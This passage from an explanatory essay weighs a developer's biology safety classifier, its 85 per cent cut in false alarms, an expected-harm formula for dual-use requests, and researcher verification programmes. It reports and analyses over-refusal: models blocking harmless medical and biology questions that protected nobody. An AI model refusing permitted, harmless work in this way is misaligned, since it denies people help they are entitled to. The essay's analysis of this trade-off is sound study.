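Both changes reduce false alarms by 85 per cent. The change in the second row leaves safety the same, so all the false alarms it removes were avoidable. In the third row, the developer gets the reduction by accepting more risk.

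Anthropic's account fits a mixture of the two. Anthropic says the new classifier is better at distinguishing harmless requests from dual-use ones, but its diagram also shows a smaller safety margin. Anthropic checked that the new classifier "would still generally trigger" for harmful and dual-use research content. That makes a large loss of safety unlikely, but the announcement doesn't include figures for how many dangerous requests either version missed. Even a few more misses could matter a lot if one of them helped somebody build a biological weapon.

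Comparing the two classifiers at equal safety would require testing both on the same dangerous requests, including disguised ones, with attackers who spend the same effort on each. Cunningham and colleagues came close to this with their earlier filters. Without such a test, the strongest evidence is the kind of request that Fable now answers. Explaining a patient's cholesterol result gives a weapon maker nothing useful, so blocking that request protected nobody. Much of the reduction was therefore probably avoidable loss, though the exact share is unknown.

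It is also unclear which fallbacks the 85 per cent covers. In August Anthropic applied the figure to all biology fallbacks, but in September it applied it to harmless questions about elementary biology and medicine. Suppose there were 100 fallbacks before the update, including 10 professional requests that are still blocked, and the other 90 were harmless. If all fallbacks fell by 85 per cent, 15 remain, and the harmless ones fell from 90 to 5, or by 94 per cent. If only the harmless ones fell by 85 per cent, between 23 and 24 remain, and the total fell by about 77 per cent.

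Anthropic defends the original filter by pointing out that refining its classifier before the release would have delayed Fable by weeks or months for everyone, including programmers and lawyers who never ask about biology. In Leike's terms, the company accepted a performance tax on some users to reduce the time-to-deployment tax on everyone. The August update shows that a better classifier was possible, but it took about two more months of work.

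### Why dual-use requests resist better classification

The requests that stayed blocked are a different problem, because a legitimate scientist and an attacker may ask for the same thing. Anthropic gives the example of live vaccines, whose makers have to grow the pathogen the vaccine protects against. Another example is captopril, a drug for high blood pressure. To develop it, scientists isolated toxic components of snake venom that make blood pressure crash. Capable attackers know about this overlap and can make their requests look like ordinary research.

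As with the earlier questions about nerve agents and fireworks, no classifier can distinguish between people who send identical words, so the developer must answer all of them or none.

A short calculation shows why the decision can go against the scientists even when almost all the users are honest. Let q be the probability that the person asking is an attacker, B the benefit of helping a legitimate user, and H the harm from helping an attacker. Both B and H count only what Fable adds to the help available from weaker models. Answering does more good than harm if

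(1 − q) B > q H

Suppose that one in 10,000 people who ask a certain virology question is an attacker, and that answering an attacker does 50,000 times as much harm as answering a scientist does good. The expected harm of answering is then about five times the expected benefit, so the developer should block the question, even though the other 9,999 people have a good reason to ask it. A filter that uses only the text of the request can't block the attacker without also blocking the scientists, so their loss is unavoidable at that level of safety. A smaller estimate of the harm could reverse the decision, and nobody can accurately measure the harm from a catastrophe that hasn't happened.

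More information about a user doesn't always show whether they intend harm. Life.ru's *Anthropic закрыла учёным доступ к Claude из-за риска создания биооружия* (2026), a Russian news item based on a New York Times report, reports that Anthropic blocked the accounts of several scientists whose biological research with Claude could have helped someone make a weapon. The company couldn't determine whether the scientists intended harm.

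### Verifying who is asking

A developer can reduce q by checking who the users are, which the text of a request doesn't reveal. In the example, suppose checking people's employers and laboratories lowers the share of attackers to one in a million. The expected harm falls to 0.05 times B, and the same request, with the same classifier score, is now worth answering.

Anthropic planned such a programme when it released Fable 5, and in June it expected some biomedical researchers to join within weeks. On 7 August it still described Fable as unusable for professional biology research and drug development. By 27 August it had enrolled the first participants, in partnership with the US government, while other biologists and chemists remained limited to Opus models.

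This became the Life Sciences Verification Program. Its members use Mythos with filters designed for professional research and development, and the other safeguards stay in place. The plan announced in June was less cautious and would have removed the biology and chemistry filters for the chosen researchers. The added caution makes sense under the calculation, because a malicious person could gain access to an honest scientist's account, and some requests may be too dangerous to answer even at a very low q. A similar Cyber Verification Program serves people who defend computer systems.

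When Anthropic released Mythos 5.1 in September, only certain US organisations could use it. Anthropic's *Introducing Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2* (9 November 2026) describes both programmes as recently expanded and invites organisations in cybersecurity or biomedical research to apply. Fable 5.2 keeps strong filters in both fields.

OpenAI similarly offers selected institutions a less restricted service through its *Life Science Research Special Access Program*, after considering factors such as their biosafety and security controls. It acknowledges that its standard safeguards can cause "high friction for some researchers" whose work is beneficial.

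Verification has drawbacks that a refusal rate doesn't measure. Applicants lose time, the developer has to pay for the checks, and a scientist without a recognised institution may be unable to get verified. OpenAI's programme, for example, accepts only institutions that already have a service agreement with the company. Even with a better classifier, an independent researcher will still get a weaker answer than a verified one who asks the same question.
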